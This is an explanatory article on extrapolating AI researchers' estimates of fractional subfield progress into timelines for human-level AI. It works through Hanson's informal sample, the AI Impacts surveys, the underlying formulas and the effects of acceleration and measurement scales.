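# Estimating the time to human-level AI from past progress in AI subfields

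## What does it mean to project a subfield's past progress forward?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually give a year by which machines will match people at most kinds of work. Another way to estimate that year is to extrapolate from the progress one area of AI has already made. If a researcher who has spent twenty years in an area judges that it came 5 percent of the way to human-level ability in that time, the remaining 95 percent would take about 380 more years at the same pace. If she had said 10 percent, the rest would take about 180.

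### Where the method came from

The method comes from *AI Progress Estimate*, an August 2012 blog post by the economist Robin Hanson. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a magazine feature, Hanson recalls that he was a physics student in 1983 when he read about some dramatic AI demonstrations, concluded that machines must be close to out-thinking people, and left for Silicon Valley. From 1985 to 1993, before he turned to economics, he did AI research at Lockheed and then at NASA's Ames centre. He now thinks he was quite wrong in 1983, and that similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950.

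Hanson specialised in reasoning with probabilities, which was then on the margin of the field. When he presented a paper on it in 1991 at IJCAI, the main international AI conference, someone in the audience asked how it could be AI, since it used maths. The probability specialists founded their own conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). Hanson went back there in 2012 with a new paper and could see what had changed in two decades. He was most impressed by a demonstration of a program that generated sentences describing simple videos. Human judges rated 26.7 percent of its 2,247 video-sentence pairs as true, and 7.9 percent as describing something salient in the video. Hanson thought this was a good result for such a hard problem, and also a sign of how much remained to be done.

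Hanson guessed that AI had come 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human level in twenty years, at least in the probability-related areas he knew best, with no noticeable acceleration. Over thirty years he saw some slowing, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a large advance. A few other people at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. If the figure was typical of AI, as he suspected, there was probably "at least a century" to go and perhaps a great many centuries. The projection depends heavily on that assumption, and a handful of people at one specialist conference cannot speak for robotics or language. Hanson acknowledged this and suggested a survey of senior experts in other areas, and he continued to add answers from researchers he met until 2017.

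Hanson also attached a rule to the question to guard against selection bias: the researcher should judge the field as people conceived of it twenty years ago. Researchers redraw their areas as they go, dropping problems they couldn't solve and naming new specialities after whatever worked, so anyone who looks back from today's list of specialities will find fast progress almost everywhere. For example, a group that set out in 1992 to make computers understand stories might have ended up with an excellent way of sorting documents by topic. Its area would have nearly reached its goal if judged as document sorting, but Hanson wants it judged as story understanding, where it would have made hardly any progress. He wrote the rule down only after the answers of October 2013, though, so it is unclear how strictly the earlier respondents applied it.

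The rule may also bias the estimate. In *AGI Timelines* (2016), the blogger Peter McCluskey says that some changes in how researchers see AI are fads but others reflect increased wisdom, and he expects many subfields from twenty years earlier to be dead ends. His example is genetic algorithms, programs that search for a solution by something like breeding and selection, which by 2016 looked fairly obsolete next to neural networks. Under Hanson's rule, slow progress in a dead end still counts towards the estimate, even if nobody needs progress in that area.

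### Subfields, human level and the outside view

A subfield is an area of AI research with its own problems and specialists. Some subfields are defined by a task, such as understanding language or grasping objects with a robot hand. Others are defined by a method, such as constraint satisfaction, which is the search for values that meet many conditions at once, as in a school timetable where no teacher has two classes in the same hour. McCluskey noticed that Hanson uses the word in both senses. A task stays relevant for as long as people want it done, but a method matters only until a better one replaces it. McCluskey adds that the answers were fairly similar for both kinds of subfield, which makes him somewhat more inclined to think the median is informative.

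Hanson asked about "human level abilities" without defining the term further, so each respondent had to decide what it meant in their own area. This is not too hard for a narrow task. A robot hand is at human level in grasping if it can pick up and handle whatever a person could, about as reliably. The standard is far higher for AI as a whole. AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence on AI timelines, uses "human-level AI" for AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do.

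A broadly capable system has reached human level in most or all of the subfields that human work draws on. To replace a home nurse, a machine would have to understand speech, recognise what it sees, handle fragile things and plan a day, and a perfect robot hand would give it only part of that. Hanson asked his respondents about single subfields, so their answers do not directly give a date for a machine that can do all of these things.

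Large surveys of researchers use even stricter definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked many of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to consider what is feasible, regardless of adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. HLMI could therefore arrive while hospitals still employed human surgeons, as long as machines could do every task, including surgery, better and more cheaply.

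In the same survey, full automation of labor is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation on those terms, including truck driver and AI researcher. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but of full automation of labor only by 2116. The gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues do not know what explains it. Anyone comparing a subfield projection with a survey date needs to know which milestone the date refers to. Both milestones require much more than human-level ability in one subfield.

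Hanson describes his calculation as an outside view, meaning a forecast based on the record of similar cases, without a model of how the present case will unfold. A family planning a new kitchen takes the outside view when it estimates the time from how long its neighbours' kitchens took. The funder Open Philanthropy offers a pure example for AI in a thought experiment. A person goes into isolation in 1956 and each year learns only how much labour and computing went into AI research and that nobody has yet built a machine with general human abilities. In 2021, this person has to estimate the probability that such a machine will exist by some later year.

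The person in isolation never has to judge what percentage of the way to human-level AI the field has covered since 1956, a question Open Philanthropy lists among those that depend heavily on judgement. That percentage, however, is the main input to Hanson's method. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which put his question to a larger group, calls the approach an "outside view" approximation. The word "approximation" seems right, because the projection rests on a record of past years but the percentage is an expert's opinion about how much work is left.

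### What the estimate was for

Hanson later used the estimate to support his book *The Age of Em* (2016), about a society of brain emulations, or "ems". An emulation is a computer simulation of a particular human brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in fine detail and run models of its cells on a fast computer, so that the simulation responds as the person would.

Hanson's book assumes that brain emulations arrive before anyone builds human-level AI by ordinary methods. If ordinary AI came first, machines could do most jobs before anyone emulated a brain, and the economy of copied people that Hanson describes would be unlikely to form. McCluskey calls the slow arrival of ordinary AI one of the book's most important assumptions.

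In *The Age of Em*, a talk with the same title as his book, Hanson compares the timetables for reaching human-level AI through ordinary software and through brain emulation. If programmers keep accumulating and improving software as they have for about seventy years, the rate his respondents report implies that they need two to four more centuries. Emulation needs cheap parallel computers, detailed brain scans and a good model of each kind of brain cell, and he thinks all of these could be ready within roughly a century. The subfield estimate does not have to be accurate for this comparison. Even if the 180 years implied by an answer of 10 percent is seventy years too long, emulations would still arrive first, provided that the guess of a century for them is sound.

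Scott Alexander criticized that proviso in *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), objecting that Hanson held the two forecasts to different standards. For AI, Hanson set aside published surveys of hundreds of researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years, and relied on experts he had met informally. For emulation, as far as Alexander could tell, he consulted no neuroscientists and cited a few hopeful futurists. The criticism does not affect the subfield answers, but it weakens Hanson's claim about which technology will come first, because that claim depends on both dates.

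Hanson later put the premise more cautiously. In his contribution to the magazine feature, written when GPT-3 and DALL-E were making news, he guessed that emulations were only "a bit more likely" than AI based on large language models to reach human level first. His median date for human-level AI was roughly 2150. That date allows for emulations as well as ordinary software, so it does not directly revise the estimate of two to four centuries.

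### What has to be true for the forecast to work

An estimate of "5 percent in twenty years" can help predict when human-level AI will arrive only if several claims hold. The first is that the fraction is meaningful, which requires a starting point, an end point and a scale between them. Test scores do not provide that scale. The video program that Hanson admired wrote a true sentence about a quarter of the time, but it may not have come a quarter of the way to matching a human observer, because the remaining errors may be much harder to remove than the ones already gone.

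Projecting past progress forward also assumes that the pace will hold. Hanson's original conclusion was explicitly about current rates of progress. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he said that past experience is a guide while researchers remain in "a similar regime", with the same kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives, but is not relevant if the regime changes.

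AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) suggests, by simple extrapolation from the answers, that human-level capability across subfields is more than a century away. Whether a typical subfield is the right guide to that date depends on how the subfields combine. If a broadly capable system needs all of them, the date depends on the slowest one, and an estimate based on a typical subfield is too short. McCluskey expects that where subfields are rival strategies for reaching intelligence, success in one will make the others unnecessary. The date would then depend on a fast subfield, and the typical estimate could be too long by centuries.

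Finally, the projection assumes that no single discovery will advance all the subfields at once. Some people expect what Hanson calls a "great grand theory" that would make everything easier. Hanson is sceptical. He told AI Impacts that in industry, education and most other areas, most of the value lies in many specific tools and little in the most general ones, and he sees no good reason to think intelligence is different. If he is wrong, an expert's honest estimate that a subfield has come 5 percent of the way to human level would be a very poor guide to the years remaining, because the subfield could be at 5 percent the year before such a discovery and close to human level soon after.

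## How does a reported fraction become a number of years?

A researcher who answers Hanson's question supplies a fraction and a number of years. Suppose her subfield covered a fraction f of the distance to human-level ability in n years. It moved at an average pace of f/n per year and still has 1 − f to go. If the pace stays the same, the rest will take:

years remaining = (1 − f) ÷ (f/n) = n(1 − f)/f

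This is the constant-pace projection. Dividing n by f, which gives the total time required, and then subtracting the n years already passed gives the same result. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (HLAI is human-level AI) uses this method, then also subtracts the years since the researcher answered. For example, if a researcher said in 2016 that her area had come a quarter of the way in ten years, the total would be 40 years, of which 30 remained in 2016 and 26 in 2020.

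For the twenty years that Hanson asked about, the projection gives:

| Fraction covered in 20 years | Years remaining at the same pace |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 |
| 5% | 380 |
| 10% | 180 |
| 20% | 80 |

The years remaining depend on one divided by the fraction, so when the fraction is small, a slight change in it changes the result a lot. An answer of 4 percent gives 480 years and 6 percent gives 313, while 19 percent gives 85 years and 21 percent gives 75. Hardly anyone can judge the state of a research area to within one percentage point, and most of the answers Hanson collected are round numbers such as 5 or 10 percent. Some people told him "less than 1 percent", which gives only a lower limit of 1,980 years and could as easily mean 5,000.

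The formula also fails for high answers, giving zero years for 100 percent and a negative number for anything higher. AI Impacts left out answers of 100 percent or more from the 2016 survey, and used 107 of the 111 responses, because it wanted to know how much progress remained in unfinished subfields. That is reasonable, but it removes the subfields that moved fastest, so the typical estimate is slightly longer than it would be for all subfields.

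In the 2016 survey, researchers measured progress from when they entered their area, rather than over a fixed twenty years. If the pace is constant, this doesn't change the estimated time remaining. Suppose an area needs 100 years in all and 40 have passed. Someone who has worked in it from the start will report 40 percent in 40 years, which leaves 60. A colleague who joined ten years ago, when 70 years of work remained, will report about 14 percent in ten years, which also leaves 60. If the answers of newcomers and veterans in the same area imply different dates, then either the pace has changed or they judge the distance differently.

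### Combining several answers

Suppose one researcher says 5 percent in twenty years and another says 15 percent. Averaging the two fractions gives 10 percent, which converts to 180 years. Converting each answer to years first gives 380 and about 113, which average about 247, or 67 years more.

When answers differ, averaging the years always gives a longer estimate than averaging the fractions and converting the result to years. Halving a fraction adds more years than doubling it removes, so low answers raise the average more than high answers lower it.

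The better order depends on why the researchers disagree. If they are judging the same subfield and are equally likely to guess too high or too low, averaging the fractions first makes more sense because their errors tend to cancel. If they work in different subfields that really have progressed at different speeds, each subfield has its own date, and 247 years is the average wait across them, but it is not a forecast for a broadly capable system.

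A single very low answer can dominate an average of years. If nine researchers say 10 percent and a tenth says 0.5 percent, the first nine answers each imply 180 years and the tenth implies 3,980, which raises the average to 560. Averaging the fractions first and then converting the result to years gives about 201.

Using the median largely avoids the problem. A higher fraction always means fewer years, so if everyone answers for the same period, the researcher with the middle fraction also has the middle number of years. An even number of answers still requires averaging the middle two, but these are usually close together. AI Impacts reports medians. It also had to convert each answer to years separately, because its respondents had worked in their areas for different lengths of time, and 20 percent in five years is much faster than 20 percent in thirty.

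### When the pace changes

AI Impacts warns that its estimates may be too long if progress keeps accelerating. The size of this effect is easy to underestimate.

Suppose the pace grows at a steady rate g, in the way that money grows at compound interest. The distance covered after t years is then proportional to e^(gt) − 1, where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The subfield covered a fraction f in the first n years. It will therefore finish at the time T when e^(gT) − 1 is 1/f times as large as e^(gn) − 1. Solving for T and subtracting the n years that have gone gives:

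years remaining = (1/g) × ln(1 + (e^(gn) − 1)/f) − n

When the pace is slowing, g is negative. The table applies the formula to the same four answers as before. The doubling and halving times are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for these subfields.

| Fraction covered in 20 years | Constant pace | Pace doubles every 20 years | Pace doubles every 10 years | Pace halves every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
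| 1% | 1,980 | 113 | 62 | never passes 2% |
| 5% | 380 | 68 | 39 | never passes 10% |
| 10% | 180 | 49 | 30 | never passes 20% |
| 20% | 80 | 32 | 20 | never passes 40% |

The 68 years can be checked without the formula. If the pace doubles every twenty years, each twenty-year period covers twice as much as the last: 5 percent, then 10, 20 and 40. That makes 75 percent after eighty years, and the remaining quarter takes about eight more. Twenty of those 88 years have already passed, leaving 68. If the pace halves every twenty years instead, the periods add 5 percent, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the total approaches 10 percent but never reaches it.

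A researcher's answer about acceleration can therefore affect the estimate more than the fraction she reports. At a constant pace, reporting 5 percent instead of 10 changes the estimate by 200 years. If the pace doubles every twenty years, the difference is only 19 years. Two researchers who both expect that doubling but report 5 and 10 percent are also much closer in their estimates than two who both report 5 percent, if one expects the doubling and the other a constant pace.

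People would find it very hard to report acceleration precisely enough. In the earlier example, a subfield covered 5 percent in twenty years. At a constant pace, 2.5 of those 5 percentage points came in the second decade. If the pace doubles every twenty years, the figure is 2.9 points, and if it doubles every ten years, it is 3.3. These three cases give estimates of 380, 68 and 39 years, but each differs from the next by less than half a percentage point of progress in one decade. The 2016 survey asked only which half of the respondent's time in the area had seen faster progress, or whether the two were about the same. About two-thirds reported acceleration, which tells us that g is positive for them but not how large it is.

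Even an answer of "no noticeable acceleration", which Hanson gave for his own area, leaves a wide range of possible times, because nobody could notice from memory a change of about 5 percent in the pace over the twenty years. If the pace rose by 5 percent in that time and kept rising at that rate, the subfield would need about 264 more years instead of 380. If it fell by a little more than 5 percent and kept falling at that rate, the subfield would never reach human level.

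The formula also assumes a particular kind of acceleration. Suppose half of the 5 percent came in the last five years because of a single improvement in methods, and the pace then stays at its new level. The subfield now covers half a percentage point a year and needs 190 more years. This is half the constant-pace estimate, but far more than 39 or 68 years. A researcher who reports recent acceleration may mean either pattern, and choosing between them requires knowing what caused the acceleration.

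### Does "distance" have a unit?

All these calculations take the fraction as given. The 2016 survey described three levels: where the area was when the researcher started, where it is now, and where it would have to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks the area studies. It then asked what fraction of the distance from the first level to the third the area had covered. Neither this question nor Hanson's specifies a unit for measuring progress in AI.

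Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that researchers often choose a performance measure because it ranks systems correctly, and that the size of the gaps between scores may not mean anything. A ranking can place today's systems above older ones and below people without showing whether they have come 5 percent or 50 percent of the way from the older systems to human performance.

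Here is an invented example. Twenty years ago a robot hand failed at 64 of every 100 grasps. Today it fails at 32, and a person fails at 1. The hand can now manage 10 of 100 kinds of household object as reliably as a person, and it started with none. Several people could describe this history accurately and still report very different fractions:

| What one counts | Fraction covered | Years remaining at a constant pace |
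|---|---|---|
| Failures removed (32 of 63) | 51% | 19 |
| Halvings of the failure rate (1 of 6) | 17% | 100 |
| Kinds of object mastered (10 of 100) | 10% | 180 |
| Research effort, if each halving takes half as much work again as the last | 4.8% | 396 |

Counting halvings measures progress by the logarithm of the error rate. A drop from 64 failures to 32 therefore counts the same as a drop from 2 to 1, even though it removes 32 times as many failures.

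Research effort is probably the best unit for the projection. If the same number of equally productive people work on a problem every year, a given fraction of the total effort takes the same fraction of the total time. But this unit requires an estimate of how much work remains on unsolved problems, and the effort going into a field rarely stays the same for decades.

For large neural networks, measuring progress by computation gives yet another result. Using a published formula for how such networks improve with scale, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much computation in training, at least once errors are fairly rare. Two halvings would then take about 8,100 times as much, so the second would account for almost all of the computation, even though the two are equal steps when progress is counted in halvings.

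### Why early fractions can be too low and late ones too high

Some scales, such as the length of task a system can finish, make progress look flat for a long time and then very steep. Suppose a task consists of many steps, each step goes wrong with probability ε, and one mistake ruins the task. The system completes a task of L steps with probability (1 − ε)^L, so the longest task it can finish half the time has ln(0.5)/ln(1 − ε) steps, or about 0.69/ε when errors are rare. A system that gets 90 percent of steps right can finish a task of about 7 steps half the time. At 99 percent, the length rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent to about 693.

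*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in accuracy on short tasks can hide large gains on long ones. It assumes that every step is equally hard and that the system never corrects itself. Real systems correct some of their mistakes, so the exact numbers won't apply to them, but the shape of the curve matters for Hanson's method.

Suppose human level in some subfield means finishing tasks of 693 steps half the time, and suppose accuracy improves by one "nine" every twenty years: from nothing to 90 percent, then to 99 and then to 99.9. The subfield will reach human level after sixty years. This is how two researchers would project its progress on the way there, one judging by the length of task and the other by the accuracy of each step:

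| Years since the start | Accuracy per step | Longest task (steps) | Projection from task length | Projection from accuracy | True years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 7 | about 2,090 years | about 2 years | 40 |
| 40 | 99% | 69 | about 360 years | under 1 year | 20 |

The researcher who looks at task length concludes after twenty years that the subfield has come 1 percent of the way, and her projection is about fifty times too long. Her colleague sees 90 percent accuracy and expects the work to be finished in about two more years, when it will take forty. Both have their facts right. They would have reached the right date by counting nines, but only because in this example the nines arrive at regular intervals.

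Counting in nines has some practical support. Andrej Karpathy, who spent about five years at Tesla, describes a "march of nines" in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has reached only the first nine, and in his experience each further nine takes about the same amount of work. This is one engineer's rule of thumb, mostly from self-driving cars, where a rare failure can injure someone. A subfield where people tolerate frequent errors may need fewer nines.

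A pass mark can make progress look even more abrupt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score that rises gradually as models grow, while the published test records only whether the score has passed a threshold. The test results show no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump. If researchers in a subfield count only solved problems, their progress could look stuck at a few percent shortly before they solve many of the rest.

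Using a smoother scale would help experts in only some cases. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of measure explains some of the sudden abilities that researchers have reported in large models, but others also show up as sharp changes in continuous measures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, and that the measure that jumps is often the one people ultimately care about. Someone who answered Hanson in 2012 could not have known which measure would look smooth ten years later.

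Late fractions can also be too high because researchers may still be underestimating the whole problem. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that solving problems in AI tends to enlarge our idea of the whole problem, since each success reveals parts of human-level ability that the solved task did not require. This lengthens a projection most, proportionally, when the reported fraction is high. Suppose the whole distance turns out to be 20 percent longer than a researcher thought. If she had reported 5 percent in twenty years, the remaining time grows by about a fifth, from 380 years to 460. If she had reported 90 percent, it triples, from about 2 years to nearly 7.

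Both errors can occur even when the distance has an obvious unit. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 to sequence human DNA, and its progress was the share of the sequence it had finished. By October 1998 that share was about 6 percent, so a constant-pace projection would have given about 125 more years. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the US genome research institute, reports that the project had 92 percent of the genome by April 2003. The same projection would then have given about one more year. The rest took until March 2022, because it included complex and highly repetitive stretches that the methods of 2003 could not read.

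We can't infer from one project how often this happens in AI. The genome project's planners had originally expected to finish in 2005, much closer to the actual date than the 1998 projection, and they were investing in better sequencing technology. They also knew roughly how long the genome was, whereas no AI researcher knows how far AI is from human-level ability.

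## What did researchers say when they were asked?

Two groups of researchers have estimated how far their subfields have come. Hanson put his question to about fifteen people between 2012 and 2017, and their median answer implies human-level AI 372 years after 2020. The corresponding median from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers is 36 years after 2020. Both figures come from constant-pace projections by AI Impacts, which assume that AI as a whole reaches human level when the median subfield does. Much of the tenfold gap is associated with how long the respondents had worked in their areas, though it is less clear why experience matters so much.

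### The informal sample

Hanson looked for people who had spent about twenty years in a field and collected answers wherever he met them, including the UAI conference, the Singularity Summit, a workshop on social computing and a few private events. The table follows the wording of his post, with a dash where he doesn't mention a change of pace.

| Year | Person | Subfield | Fraction covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
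|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few others at UAI | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | None noticeable |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticeable |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticeable |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Less than 1% | – |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | – |
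| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level 20 years earlier | – |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Less than 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Peter Norvig | Language and search | No figure | – |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | About 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | – |
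| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster, but only in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years earlier, now past it | – |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster, but only in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations that humans can understand | Less than 0.5% | – |

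Norvig, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, said he agreed with both Cardie and Faltings. He thought that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that deeper question answering still had far to go. He also said that computers had far surpassed people in how many pages they could find that were relevant to a search query. A single percentage for "language" would hide these differences.

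AI Impacts keeps its own table of these answers, which differs slightly from the post. It lists Hall's answer as 1 percent, though she said less than 1 percent. It also lists acceleration as "positive" for Kelley, Kautz and Legault, though they had noticed it only in the last few years. This matters because human-level AI would be much further away if progress had recently stepped up to a new pace than if the pace kept doubling.

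The summary line above that table is out of date. According to that line, only one respondent, in the slowest-moving subfield, observed acceleration. This description fits Dollar and was correct when AI Impacts published the page in December 2014, but the table now shows that four of the nine respondents who commented on the pace observed acceleration. All four answered in 2014 or later, whereas everyone who answered in 2012 had noticed no acceleration.

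The median of 372 years comes from Mitchell's 2012 answer of 5 percent, which implies 380 more years from 2012, or 372 from 2020. Her answer ranks eighth by years remaining among the fifteen rows other than Norvig's, counting constraint satisfaction as already finished.

With so few people, the median depends a good deal on how one counts them. The next shorter projection after Mitchell's is about 239 years, based on the 7.5 percent midpoint in the UAI row, which represents several people. If there were three of them and each had a separate row, the median would be 239 years.

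Some of the other rows hardly fit the question. Meese studies human vision, so his 5 percent may describe how well scientists understand human sight rather than how well machines see. Boden answered for no particular subfield, and Hanson gives no number of years for Husfeldt's answer. Without these three, the median falls to about 207 years. All of these figures are within Hanson's range of two to four centuries, so the sample supports that range better than the specific figure of 372 years.

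Researchers in the same or neighbouring areas also disagreed. Faltings and Kautz both thought that constraint satisfaction had reached human level twenty years earlier, but Rossi said that the closely related field of constraint reasoning had come 10 percent of the way and that progress was slowing. They may have had different tasks in mind. A computer can fill in a large school timetable much faster than a person can, but someone still has to find out which conditions the teachers care about and write them down. A researcher who counts that step as part of the field will think it has a long way to go. On language, Cardie said 20 percent and Kautz said 10, which extrapolate to 80 and 180 more years.

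### The 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. Respondents differed only slightly from a random sample of non-respondents in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. This is a much better sample than the people one economist happened to meet, although it covers only machine learning.

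Each person received a random selection of the questions, and 111 answered the one about fractions. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives the wording (ESPAI stands for Expert Survey on Progress in AI). Respondents named the AI research area they had worked in longest and how many years they had worked in it. They then gave the fraction covered since they started and said which half of that time had seen faster progress. They had already answered a question about when machines would outperform people, which may have influenced the percentage they chose.

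The question differs from Hanson's in two ways that could raise the answers. It leaves out his rule that researchers should judge the area as people conceived of it at the start. It also defines human level by the tasks the area studies, and researchers tend to study tasks on which they can make progress. For some of the areas respondents named, such as optimization and manifold learning (finding simple structure in data with many variables), human level is hard to define because people don't do this work unaided.

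AI Impacts used 107 of the answers and got a median projection of 36 years from 2020, or 40 years from the survey. Researchers who were asked directly for a date also gave a median of 40 years. Grace and colleagues report a median career length of six years, and someone with six years in an area would have to answer about 13 percent to produce a projection of 40 years. The answers varied widely, and four of the 107 imply more than 1,000 years.

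Sixty-seven percent of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 10 percent said it had been faster in the first half. For a person with six years in the area, though, each half is only three years long. Most respondents were therefore comparing roughly 2013–2016 with 2010–2013, while Hanson's respondents looked back on twenty years.

AI Impacts also separated people who had named the whole field, usually as "machine learning" or "deep learning", from those who had named a narrower area such as robotics. The median was 32 years for the broad answers and 44 for the narrow ones. AI Impacts notes that one would expect the reverse if human-level performance in machine learning as a whole implies human-level performance in each of its parts. Perhaps people who answer for the whole field think mainly of its best-known successes, while roboticists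 think of the many tasks robots still fail at.

The reported sizes of these two groups cannot both be right. AI Impacts gives 69 broad answers and 70 narrow ones, a total of 139, but it used only 107. The groups don't seem to overlap, since three broad answers and one narrow answer imply more than 1,000 years, and the full set has four such answers. One of the sizes is probably a slip. The 69 may have been copied from the number of respondents with less than ten years in their area, which is also 69. The medians could still be correct, because the overall median of 36 lies between them, as it should.

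### Why experienced researchers imply longer waits

Hanson had an explanation for the gap between the surveys. In an email to AI Impacts in February 2020 he pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in a field, and he suggested limiting the 2016 sample in the same way. AI Impacts did this and got the following medians, in which the eight people in the last row are also among the 38 in the row above:

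| Years in the area | Respondents | Median years remaining, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 69 | 24 |
| 10 or more | 38 | 86 |
| 20 or more | 8 | 142 |

The median for people with at least twenty years of experience is closer to the informal sample's: the two differ by a factor of 2.6 instead of ten. But this group has only eight people. Their median is halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, and one answer implies more than 1,000 years, so a couple of different respondents could easily have moved the median by decades.

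AI Impacts suggests that one reason for the effect of experience is that most of the progress happened recently. Newcomers have seen only the fast years, while veterans average them with the slow ones. This probably explains part of the effect, since many respondents reported faster progress in the second half.

Steady acceleration has less effect than one might expect, though. If two researchers with 5 and 25 years in the same subfield both report its progress accurately, their projections agree when the pace is constant. If the pace doubles every ten years, the more experienced researcher's projection is about 1.8 times as long as the other's, and if it doubles every five years, about 2.6 times. But the survey medians for the least and most experienced groups, counted from 2016, are 28 and 146 years, a ratio of 5.2. With accurate reports, the two researchers' projections could differ by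 a factor of 5 at most, and only if the subfield had made all of its progress in the last five years.

A few areas may have come close to that by 2016. Kelley and Legault told Hanson that their fields had accelerated only in the last few years. Yet Legault still estimated that robotics had come only 5 percent of the way to human level in the whole twenty years. Even if all of that progress had come in the last five years and the faster pace then continued, robotics would need another 95 years.

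AI Impacts also suggests that less experienced researchers may think progress is more significant than it really is. Comparing people within one subfield would help to test this. A veteran has seen all the progress that a newcomer has seen, so unless the subfield has gone backwards, the fraction she reports should be at least as large as his. If hers is smaller, they must disagree about the distance, and recent acceleration cannot explain the difference. Such a disagreement would not show who was right, because veterans have seen promising methods fail but may also underrate a method that has displaced their own.

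The dates researchers gave directly are some evidence against this explanation. Grace and colleagues found that seniority, measured in years since starting a PhD, did not predict when respondents expected HLMI. In their regression, one standard deviation more seniority went with a wait about 10 percent longer, too small an effect to distinguish from zero. If newcomers were too impressed by recent progress in general, they should have given noticeably earlier dates. Newcomers might still overrate their own area without being especially optimistic about AI as a whole.

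Another possibility is that researchers pay little attention to how long they have been in the area. When asked how far their subfield has come, they may compare today's systems with a person and give the same figure whether they arrived five years ago or twenty. The projection then depends mostly on how long the researcher has worked in the area. An answer of 10 percent from someone with 5 years in the area implies a total of 50 years, with 45 remaining. The same answer from someone with 20 years in the area implies a total of 200 years, with 180 remaining.

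The 2016 medians fit this pattern well. AI Impacts reports the years remaining for each group but not the fractions, so the table below works backwards from a guess at the typical career:

| Years in the area | Median years remaining, from 2016 | Assumed typical career | Fraction that gives this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 28 | 5 years | 15% |
| 10 or more | 90 | 15 years | 14% |
| 20 or more | 146 | 25 years | 15% |

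The match is so close partly because of the assumed career lengths. If the typical newcomer had 3 years instead of 5, the first fraction would be 10 percent. But if everyone were describing the same steady progress, the fractions should differ far more. If newcomers had seen 15 percent in 5 years, people with 25 years in the area should have seen about 47 percent.

Similar fractions would also result if nearly all the progress had happened in the last five years, so these medians don't show which explanation is right. A better test would use only the respondents who said that progress had been about equally fast in both halves of their time in the field. Since they reported no acceleration, those with longer careers should report larger fractions. If they don't, it becomes much more likely that respondents neglected the elapsed time. The published analysis by AI Impacts does not make this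 comparison.

Which projections to trust depends on which explanation is right. If progress really sped up and the new pace lasts, the newcomers' shorter projections are the better guide. If respondents neglect the elapsed time, newcomers' projections are shorter mainly because they have spent fewer years in the field. For example, if respondents were thinking of all the progress since AI research began in 1956, an answer of 15 percent in 2016 would mean 15 percent in 60 years. At that pace, the remaining 85 percent would take another 340 years, which is not far from the median of the informal sample.

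Veterans and newcomers may also work in different areas. The 2016 question was about the area a person had worked in longest, so someone who moved to deep learning in 2013 after fifteen years on planning algorithms would have answered for planning. New researchers are more likely to join areas that are doing well, while people who have spent twenty years on one problem are usually working on one that nobody solved in that time. Both groups could then be right about their own areas. AI Impacts reports results by experience and by breadth of area, but not by both together, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between the groups comes from the areas they work in.

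Differences between areas probably also explain some of the remaining gap between 142 and 372 years. Hanson had answers from researchers in analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 sample named as their area. He also asked people, at least after October 2013, to judge their field by its original aims. With only eight people on one side of the comparison and about fifteen on the other, chance could explain much of the rest.

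### The later surveys

AI Impacts has repeated its survey three times, so it could now have a much larger set of fractions. The questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* contains the same questions, in a block called "HLMI Outside view". However, the results page for that survey, which received 738 responses, does not include results for the fractions.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that year's questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so the survey probably asked for the fraction again. Grace and colleagues report only the answers about pace. Most respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. They had worked in it for a median of 5 years, so the typical respondent was comparing two periods of two and a half years, slightly shorter than in 2016.

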